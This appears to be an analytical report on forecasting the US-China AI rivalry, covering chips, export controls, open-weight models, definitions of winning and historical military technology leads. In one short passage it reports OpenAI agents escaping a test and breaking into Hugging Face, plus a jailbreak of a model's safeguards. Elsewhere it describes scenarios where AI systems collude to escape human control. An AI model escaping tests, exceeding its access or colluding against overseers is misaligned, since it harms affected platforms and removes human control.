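# Predicting the outcome of great-power competition in AI: what decides it, how to measure it, and what past technology races show

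## The United States, China and the AI rivalry

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments regard AI as a source of wealth, military strength and influence abroad, and each restricts what the other can buy to build it. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race", although both sides depend on suppliers and customers elsewhere. Analysts disagree about what would count as winning and about which of five factors will decide the outcome: the lead in technology, the adoption of AI, economic resilience, alliances or the handling of crises.

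### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Most today are large language models, programs that compute their output using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the program predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. Developers then train the model further, using problems with checkable answers and human ratings of its replies. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes processing power, and more users and longer tasks require more of it.

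All this needs compute, data and researchers. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs the models, and Chinese developers say they don't have enough of it. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses at each step), while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. His remark appears in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two countries' technology industries by the research firm Rhodium Group. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, since his listeners might pay for more compute, but Alibaba and Zhipu AI had also attributed their lag to a lack of compute earlier that year. Rhodium Group adds that the shortage also leaves China with fewer researchers. Laboratories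 with few chips run few experiments, so they train fewer experts, and good researchers leave for places where they can try more ideas.

The gap between the two countries is less clear in data, since much of the raw material is public text. But China's government holds large stores of information that private companies cannot easily access, and Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that opening them to developers could give Chinese models an edge. Nobody has yet measured any benefit from doing so.

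Developers can also avoid much of the cost of starting from nothing through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, records accusations of large-scale distillation against the Chinese laboratories Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Rhodium Group concedes that it is hard to establish from outside how much of China's progress depends on distillation. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because Washington is considering measures to block the practice.

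### Chips and electricity

An advanced AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. China has trouble making both. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei on an older, less efficient process because it cannot get the newest machinery under export rules. Memory may be the tighter limit. Three foreign firms now supply high-bandwidth memory to the whole world, and Rhodium Group expects Huawei's output of finished chips to depend on how soon a Chinese company, CXMT, can mass-produce it. High-bandwidth memory is therefore a chokepoint, a supply that few producers control and buyers cannot quickly replace.

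China has an advantage in electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 the country will have enough for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. But Chinese hardware is less efficient. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia hardware. If that ratio holds, China would still have enough power to match American compute in 2030, so its main constraint is chips. American companies can get chips but have to wait for grid connections, permits and generating equipment.

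### Export controls and open-weight models

Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. The United States imposed its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and gave the purpose as keeping China from technology that would modernise its military.

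Since then, the United States has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026 the bureau began to judge applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Among other conditions, the rule required that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Guidance of 31 May confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies even at sites outside China, according to the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). On 16 November the administration issued rules on remote access to rented compute, which Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes as the latest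 step to limit the training of Chinese models on American chips. Suppliers now need permission before selling to a data centre that offers Chinese companies more than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, from Voice of America's Ukrainian service. Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. Beijing replied that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security, and promised countermeasures.

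China can also restrict exports. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for goods made anywhere in the world that contain as little as 0.1% of Chinese dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in nearly all high-strength magnets. It postponed the measure under a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Forecasters looking several years ahead should therefore assume that the controls on both sides will change at short notice.

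Anyone can copy and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no government can recall it once people have downloaded it. The owner of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and can cut customers off. Two events in 2026 showed buyers the difference. Anthropic, an American developer, suspended its Fable 5 model for all users within days of launch, after someone found a way round its safeguards and an export-control shutdown followed. And when AI agents from OpenAI, another American developer, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, safety rules stopped commercial American models from helping with the defence. Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

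### Two strategies

The American government wants to win what the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It leaves most of the work and nearly all of the spending to private companies. Its own role is to remove regulation, speed up permits for factories and power lines, promote American systems abroad and enforce the chip controls. The money has gone to frontier AI. American firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group.

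China's leaders give priority to putting AI to use. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) directs every province and ministry to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group dates the second target to 2029, but the official text gives 2030. The text does not define penetration, so it would be hard to tell whether China had met either target. A companion policy for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in that sector.

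Cheap open-weight models fit this plan. They make better use of scarce compute, firms can adapt them to their own work, and they spread easily to other countries. In its text, the State Council describes AI as an international public good and promises to help developing countries. President Xi Jinping has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), a report by India's The Daily Jagran. The weakness of these models is that anyone may copy them, so they earn their makers little, and some Chinese developers have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users. Beijing may also grow warier of open release as models become more dangerous.

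JPMorganChase treats the two approaches as rival theories of victory. Both are bets about conversion, which means turning technical capability into wealth, military strength or influence. The United States is betting that superior models will yield an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an economy, an army or the world, will count for more. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, since the White House plan also promotes adoption and open-weight models, and China's *15th Five Year Plan*, for 2026 to 2030, calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies, as well as studies for very large computing clusters.

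Chinese laboratories also pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Zhipu AI's founder, Tang Jie, restated that goal to employees in July 2026, and DeepSeek shares it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The state is more guarded. The Five Year Plan speaks of "exploring pathways towards general AI", and the English version from Xinhua, the official news agency, uses the full term "artificial general intelligence" (*China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*, 2026). Trivium China identifies the plan's wording as the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document, and reads "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts whether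 ever-larger models are the only way to reach AGI.

Opinion in China is less uniform than the official texts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the state-run Global Times in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and hoped instead for progress in making AI affordable. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, worries about the most advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and he argues that until China has an equivalent, the United States can see China's weaknesses while its own stay hidden. Arcesati, writing from Europe in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cautions that fully embracing AI does not guarantee success.

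### The other countries involved

American strength in chips depends partly on foreign companies. Nvidia designs the leading processors, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the American firm Micron has the rest. Chip factories need machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These toolmakers have a commercial interest in China, where foreign firms still hold about three quarters of the market for chipmaking equipment. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their firms from servicing some machines already in China.

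Rhodium Group counts most of America's partners as one bloc, the "G7+": the G7, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Measured this way, the American side looks much stronger than the United States alone. But this assumes that all these governments would act together under pressure, and Rhodium Group acknowledges that their attitudes to China differ.

The EU, India and the Gulf states buy AI from both the United States and China and are building data centres of their own. Projects announced in India since 2025 would total nearly 20 gigawatts if developers completed them all, and the EU and Saudi Arabia also have large plans. For now, only the United States can supply the hardware at that scale. Huawei reportedly sought to place small numbers of its chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts came to little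 under the threat of American displeasure. Countries' preferences between the two powers also vary by product. India increasingly prefers non-Chinese suppliers of network equipment, yet it has signalled that it will follow China's choice of radio frequencies for mobile broadband, as have Brazil and several EU countries.

### The five factors

Each factor has its advocates, and their reasons differ in kind.

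- The technological lead would decide everything if, as one school described by Amadori and colleagues holds, AI that improves itself gave the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
- Adoption matters most to those who see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, raises productivity in most sectors only after a long period of use, so that the best user gains more than the inventor.
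- Economic resilience, the ability to keep building and using AI through a supply cut, a financial fall or a conflict, ranks first for analysts who note that China could halt much of the American build-out by withholding raw materials.
- Alliances are decisive in Rhodium Group's view because China combines a vast protected market with vast production, and the United States can match that scale only together with its partners.
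- Crisis management could override the other four, since a government that expected to lose the race for superhuman AI might try to sabotage or attack its rival first, a danger that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has raised.

These factors overlap. If Taiwan's chip exports stopped, the United States would lose some of its lead, its economy would suffer and its alliances would come under strain, all in the same weeks. Of these factors, crisis management has the shortest track record. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*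 (2026).

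## Deciding which outcome to forecast

A forecaster has to specify an outcome before judging how much any of the five factors matters. "Who will win?" is too vague a question to forecast, because people in Washington alone mean at least four different things by winning, and a country could achieve one of them without the others.

### What people mean by winning

Some people define winning as being first to AGI. The USCC's 2024 report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin attributes Washington's strategy to a belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, which he thinks needs closer examination. One difficulty with this definition is that China may not be trying to reach AGI first. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a committee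 of the US Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Others define winning as making the largest economic gain. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, expects adoption to decide who gains most and judges that China is probably ahead. Part of its evidence is that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, which shows how fast Chinese factories are automating but is weak evidence of AI use elsewhere in the economy.

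A third definition of winning is having the most widely used AI abroad. Kahl and Mitre report in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used the American "tech stack", and losing if 80% used China's. This rule doesn't cover results between the two extremes. It also gives no way to assign mixed cases to either side, and a Brazilian company could run Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model on Nvidia chips. Counting downloads, which The Cipher Brief puts at more than 700 million for Qwen, would not help much because one user may download a model many times.

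The fourth possible outcome is military superiority. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, disagrees about what speed would achieve. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), reports his view that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed services absorb it. Outsiders will also struggle to tell who is superior unless there is a war.

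In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject all such definitions, arguing that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months after its release. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how. For AI, they think a military victory would last only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research or frightened it into permanent submission. Australia's Lowy Institute has also published doubts about the race metaphor.

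The objection is a good argument against declaring a permanent winner but a weaker one against forecasting, because even if the contest never ends, we can still forecast where each country will stand on a given date. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Kahl and Mitre, describes one possible outcome, an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which each country leads in different parts of AI. They divide the contest into five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries could lose. They give the United States a narrow lead in innovation and consider its position in the others much less secure.

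CSET also notes that AI may change what makes a country powerful, as industrialisation did when it made factories and certain raw materials decisive. So a forecaster who defines winning by today's sources of power, such as chips, could be measuring the wrong thing by 2036. It is safer to forecast results that governments will still care about then.

### Why building AGI would not settle the matter

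*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, considers a world in which AGI exists or is about to. Stokes argues that even then, the country that built AGI would not automatically dominate. It would still have to turn AGI into power, and might sometimes fail, because AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives.

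He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** The country that puts AGI to work could produce more, and so afford more of everything else.
- **Influence over the global information environment.** Whoever supplies the systems through which people get their information could shape what they read and believe.
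- **New military capabilities.** These might include better weapons, planning or cyberattacks, provided that the armed forces can use them.
- **Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.** AI systems might pursue goals that their developers never intended, and the country that built them could be the first to suffer.
- **Downstream political effects.** AGI could strengthen a government or turn its citizens against it. Kahl and Mitre note that Beijing sees automation as an answer to an ageing workforce, while mass unemployment could destabilise the United States.

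Only the first three work mainly in the owner's favour. Loss of control could cost both countries power, and the political effects could go either way. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation", so the list is not evidence of how likely each mechanism is. But it shows the error in a common shortcut, treating the chance of building AGI first as the chance of dominating. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a 70% chance that the United States gets it first if it arrives, and a 30% chance that being first brings dominance if it does. The American chance of dominance through AGI is the product of the three, about 10%.

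It may also be hard to establish who reached AGI first. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive as a distinct, visible event. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), in its account of the report, explains that spies would also struggle to see AGI coming because, unlike a nuclear programme, an AGI programme uses chips, data centres, electricity and staff that all have ordinary civilian uses.

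### Outcomes without a winner

Forecasters who think in terms of two contestants tend to leave out the cases in which both lose. They can check for this omission against the eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written at RAND, an American research organisation. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains power from it.

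| Scenario | Who develops AGI | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States and its allies adopt AGI fastest and restrict their rivals' access to chips and data | United States |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | The United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and America loses its clear economic and military edge | US adversaries |
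| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | AGI becomes cheap, and governments cannot cope with everyone who has it | Neither |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | An accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both powers partly evade | Neither |
| The New '90s | One leader | American companies and their government build AGI more than a year before anyone else | United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | AGI strengthens China's system, while unemployment and unrest weaken America | China |
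| The AGI Coup | One leader | AI systems built by a few companies work together and escape human control | Neither |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | China fears permanent inferiority and turns to military escalation, perhaps over Taiwan | Neither |

In half of the scenarios, neither side gains. That share is not a probability, because Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, and say that the set is incomplete. The experts they interviewed, most of them AI specialists, generally disliked describing the result as America "winning" or "losing".

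Two of the paper's classifications also need care. It counts Cold War 2 as a gain for America's adversaries, although the scenario ends in rough parity, because it measures each country against its position before AGI. It also counts the case in which both powers gain on the rest of the world under the scenarios where only one does, on the grounds that one side usually gains more. For India or the EU, however, that case may matter most.

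### What a usable question needs

A forecasting question must specify in advance the actors, the date, the measure, the threshold and who will judge the result. One test is to imagine a clairvoyant who can see all of 2036 but doesn't know the questioner's intentions. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what "ahead" means, the question is incomplete.

"Who will win the AI race?" can be replaced by three questions that pass this test reasonably well:

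- **Q1:** Is the best US model at least six months ahead of the best Chinese one?
- **Q2:** Which economy had the faster productivity growth over the decade?
- **Q3:** Has either side forced the other to yield on a core security interest?

One workable set of rules would be the following.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Developers whose parent company is based in the United States or mainland China | The two national economies | The two governments |
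| Date | 31 December 2036 | Annual data from 2026 to 2036 | From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 |
| Measure | Months since a US model first matched the score of China's best model | Average yearly growth in real output per worker | Reversal of a listed position under military, cyber or economic pressure |
| Threshold | Six months | A difference of 0.25 percentage points a year; anything smaller is a tie | The reversal lasts at least a year |
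| Judge | A testing body named in advance, counting only models it has tested | The International Labour Organization's figures as they stand at the end of 2037 | Five of seven named specialists, most of them from third countries |

The answer to Q1 can depend on how the capability lag is measured. Suppose that an American model reaches a certain score in May 2036, that China's best model matches it in September, and that China releases nothing better by the end of December. Counting from release to release gives a lag of four months. Counting to the end of the year gives almost eight, which changes the answer from no to yes. Q1 counts to the end of the year because, under release-to-release counting, a country that stopped releasing models would never fall further behind. A "no" covers parity and a five-month American lead as well as a Chinese lead.

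Q2 has a different weakness, which is that it also counts growth that AI didn't cause. China's output per worker is lower than America's, so China has more room to catch up even without AI. Suppose, again for illustration, that productivity would have grown by 4% a year in China and 1.5% in the United States without AI, and that AI adds 0.3 points in China and a full point in America. China then wins Q2, with annual growth of 4.3% against 2.5%. Yet by 2036 AI has made American workers about 10% more productive than they would otherwise have been, and Chinese workers only about 3%. Forecasters who want to know which country gained more from AI should therefore record at the start how much growth they expect in each country without it, and compare the results with that baseline.

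Q3 requires the most judgement. The panel needs a written list of each country's core interests before the period begins. China's might include its claim to Taiwan and the Communist Party's hold on power, and America's might include the defence of its treaty allies and its nuclear deterrent. Trade concessions would not count, so the answer would stay "neither" despite Beijing's decision to postpone its rare-earth licences under the trade truce. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could presumably force its rival to yield, but so might one that mounted a successful blockade with little help from AI. If a country did yield, the panel would therefore have to judge separately whether AI was the cause.

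### How the answers can diverge

Q1 has two possible answers, Q2 has three and Q3 has four (neither side yields, one does, the other does, or both do on different issues), which makes 24 combinations. The White House plan assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will also get the economic and military benefits. Only some of the combinations fit that assumption, and others are at least as easy to imagine.

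The United States could keep its six-month lead in models while China's productivity grows faster and neither side yields in a crisis. This would fit the asymmetric world in *The Myth of the AI Race*, where American companies sell the most advanced services and China puts slightly weaker models into machines and factories. Or Chinese laboratories could close the gap while American productivity grows faster. American companies can run Chinese open-weight models too, and Pavel and colleagues allow that following quickly may be enough to get the benefits of AI. The United States could also lead in both models and productivity growth but yield in a crisis, if China feared falling permanently behind and was willing to take greater risks.

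None of the three questions deals properly with loss of control. In the AGI Coup scenario, American models might be a year ahead and output per worker might be rising fast, but neither government would be in charge. A forecaster should give such outcomes their own probability instead of counting them as a "yes" on Q1.

### If the date were 2029

Changing the forecast date to the end of 2029 would give more weight to the technological lead, because much of what decides it is already in place. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*. This compute advantage may not produce a wide lead in models. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, describes the democracies' compute advantage as substantial but says China's models are not far behind.

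Adoption would count for much less, because three years may be too short for companies to reorganise around AI, and ordinary recessions and recoveries could hide any effect on productivity. Pruet and colleagues compare today's use of AI with the early use of electricity, when factory owners replaced the old central power source with an electric one and left the rest of the plant unchanged. Adoption should matter more by 2036, though CSET points out that industrialisation took decades, so even ten years could be too few.

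Economic resilience and alliances would probably matter more to the outcome in 2029 than to a later one. Neither country has much time before then to replace the memory chips, machines or refined minerals it imports, so a supply cut would hurt more. With ten years to build factories, both could reduce that dependence.

The forecast period is harder to choose for crisis management. A shorter period leaves less time for something to go wrong. If the chance of a forced concession were a hypothetical 1% a year, it would be about 3% over three years and nearly 10% over ten. But the risk may vary from year to year. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field, could arrive in three to five years if the industry's expectations about scaling hold, but stresses that other researchers doubt it. On the fastest of those timetables,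 a forecast question ending in 2029 would close just as one country seemed about to pull far ahead, when its rival would have the strongest motive to act.

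## How long past military technology leads lasted and what they won

Q3 is whether the United States or China will force the other to yield on a core security interest by the end of 2036. A forecaster can start from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases. It is useful to measure how many years passed before a rival matched a new military technology, and how often the leader used those years to extract something important.

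### Twelve leads

*The Race for Military Dominance*, by the historian Max Boot, states how long rivals lagged behind on the Prussian needle gun (an early breech-loading rifle), the battleship HMS Dreadnought and the atomic bomb. *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich in The National Interest, covers the longbow, Napoleon's army, the French ironclads and blitzkrieg, mostly without exact dates, so those lags are approximate. Each lag is measured from the battle, launch or test that showed rivals the technology worked.

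| Lead | Shown to work | First match by a rival | Lag in years | What the leader gained meanwhile | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English longbow tactics | 1346 | France, late 15th century | 100+ | Victories and territory in France | No, England had lost nearly all of it by 1453 |
| Napoleon's army | About 1800 | Other European powers, after at least a decade | 10+ | Control of much of Europe | No, it ended by 1815 |
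| French seagoing ironclad | 1859 | Britain, 1860 | 1 | Alarm in Britain, little else | No |
| Prussian needle gun | 1866 | France, by 1870 | Under 4 | Victory over Austria and leadership of northern Germany | Yes, the German Empire followed in 1871 |
| HMS Dreadnought | 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 | A head start in building the new type | No |
| German blitzkrieg | 1939 | Soviet Union, about 1942 | About 3 | Conquest of France and much of Europe | No, it ended in 1945 |
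| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 | Japan's surrender, little from Moscow | Japan's surrender did |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 | No clear concession | No |
| Soviet satellite | October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 0.3 | Prestige, and proof of long-range rockets | No |
| Landing people on the Moon | 1969 | Nobody so far | 57+ | Prestige | Yes |
| American precision strike | 1991 | China and Russia, 2010s | 20+ | Quick victories over weaker countries | Partly |
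| American stealth aircraft | 1989 | China, 2017 | 28 | Access to heavily defended targets | Partly |

The choice of starting date matters most for the needle gun. Prussia adopted it in 1841, but France didn't introduce a comparable rifle, the Chassepot, until 1866, the year Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz. Counting from adoption makes the lag about 25 years instead of under four. France had the better rifle when it fought Prussia in 1870 but still lost, so Prussia lost its technical lead but kept the gains the needle gun had helped it win.

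The end of a lead can be just as hard to date. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis from the US Air Force's Air University, dates the stealth lead from the mid-1980s to 2002, or about 18 years. By 2002, China and Russia were developing defences to keep American forces at a distance. The table instead counts from the first combat use of stealth, in Panama, until a comparable aircraft, China's J-20, entered service. The end of the hydrogen bomb lead is similarly ambiguous, because the Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear design in 1953, two years before its first true two-stage bomb.

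The figure for precision weapons is the least reliable. CNAS (2019) credits American military technology with a decisive advantage over regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War, but an advantage over countries like Iraq doesn't show how long the United States led China. The lag would also nearly double if it were measured from 1972, when American aircraft dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia, roughly as many as they dropped in the Gulf War of 1991.

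### The median and what it leaves out

| Cases counted | Number | Median lag in years | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven leads of four years or less | 7 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Those seven and stealth | 8 | 3 | 5.8 |
| The same, with precision strike and the Moon landing | 10 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| All twelve | 12 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Only leads that began in 1945 or later | 6 | 12 | 18.7 |

Seven of the twelve leads lasted four years or less, five lasted ten years or more, and none fell in between. A forecast for a new technology therefore depends on which group it belongs to, and the median of about four years is a poor guide. Adding long leads to the list barely changes the median, because it depends on how many there are and not on how long they lasted. The means are too low because several of the long leads, including the Moon landing, are still running or are otherwise minimum figures.

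The list is also biased toward short leads, because historians write about races, in which a rival is trying to catch up. Most of these cases involve pairs of powers that had similar industries and watched each other closely, the conditions under which copying is fastest. Boot mentions much longer leads that no such list includes, those over the Mongols, who missed the gunpowder revolution, and over the Chinese, Turks and Indians, who missed the industrial one. Including them would lengthen the median, as would including new weapons that rivals chose not to copy, although most of those probably gave no useful advantage.

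The column of gains is also biased, because people remember the needle gun and blitzkrieg for the wars they helped win. An equally good rifle in a country that stayed at peace would not be in the table. The table therefore probably overstates the share of leads that "won something". It probably also understates the lags in contests between unequal powers, but that matters less here because China is close enough to the United States in industry and science.

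In five of the twelve cases, the leader forced a comparable power to give up something vital. The powers that conceded were France in the Hundred Years' War, Napoleon's continental enemies, Austria in 1866, France in 1940 and Japan in 1945. All five concessions came in war, and none came from a country with nuclear weapons, which both contestants in AI have.

### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon yet made, and it had already used it twice. This makes the period a strong test of whether a technological lead can make a rival yield without a war.

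American leaders hoped that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would make up for the Soviet Union's much larger army in Europe. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also expected it to give him leverage in negotiations. He went to London in September 1945 to seek more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. The conference ended without an agreement. In December Moscow accepted a few extra ministers in both countries, but the communists remained in control.

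In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have taken over dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were in place. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports that reading, because the Soviet Union would have had to submit to inspection and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more.

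The American nuclear monopoly did not reverse the Soviet Union's tightening hold on Eastern Europe. Stalin had promised free elections in Poland at Yalta in February 1945, but the communists rigged the Polish vote in January 1947. They also took over Hungary by stages and seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

In June 1948 Stalin cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state or to push them out of the city. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The city survived on an airlift of more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without achieving either aim.

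The Berlin blockade can support either side of the argument about nuclear coercion. The American nuclear monopoly neither prevented the blockade nor ended it quickly. But Soviet forces never shot down the airlift's transport aircraft, and fear of an atomic war may be one reason. The bomb may also have discouraged an invasion of Western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. Such deterrence would be a large benefit, but it would not make Q3 resolve "yes", because it does not make a rival give up a position it already holds.

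The best evidence for coercion comes from Iran. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in March 1946 and left in May, after protests from Washington and the United Nations. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised Moscow an oil concession, which may also explain the withdrawal. Northern Iran also mattered less to Stalin than Poland did.

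The American atomic monopoly won so little partly because there were very few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) counts nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, and crews had to assemble each one before use. Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe while American bombers were still at work. The threat was also hard to believe, because carrying it out would have meant starting another world war over issues such as the makeup of Romania's cabinet.

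Spying shortened the American atomic monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union at least two years' warning of the plutonium bomb, according to Brow. The first Soviet test came well before senior Americans expected it. The hydrogen bomb did no more for American bargaining power than the atomic bomb had. In 1956, the United States had far more bombs and bombers than the Soviet Union, but it did not intervene when Soviet tanks put down the Hungarian uprising.

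### Does nuclear superiority win disputes?

Two studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one country demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Countries with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for countries without them. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped.

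Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, divided them into 26 pairs of opponents, and scored each side separately. The country with more warheads achieved its basic aims in 14 of 26 cases (54%), and the country with fewer in 4 of 26 (15%). Kroenig argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take more.

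Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. In Kroenig's data a country can win by defending what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Both findings could be true if superiority helps a country stand firm but not take things from others. Each dataset also has a weakness. Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases may be unusually hard, because governments tend to make public threats after quieter pressure has failed. Kroenig's 52 observations come from 20 crises, so they are far from independent. In several of those crises, the country with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces in the area.

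The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why it is hard to tell what a military lead won. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba. But the US Navy controlled the surrounding sea, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

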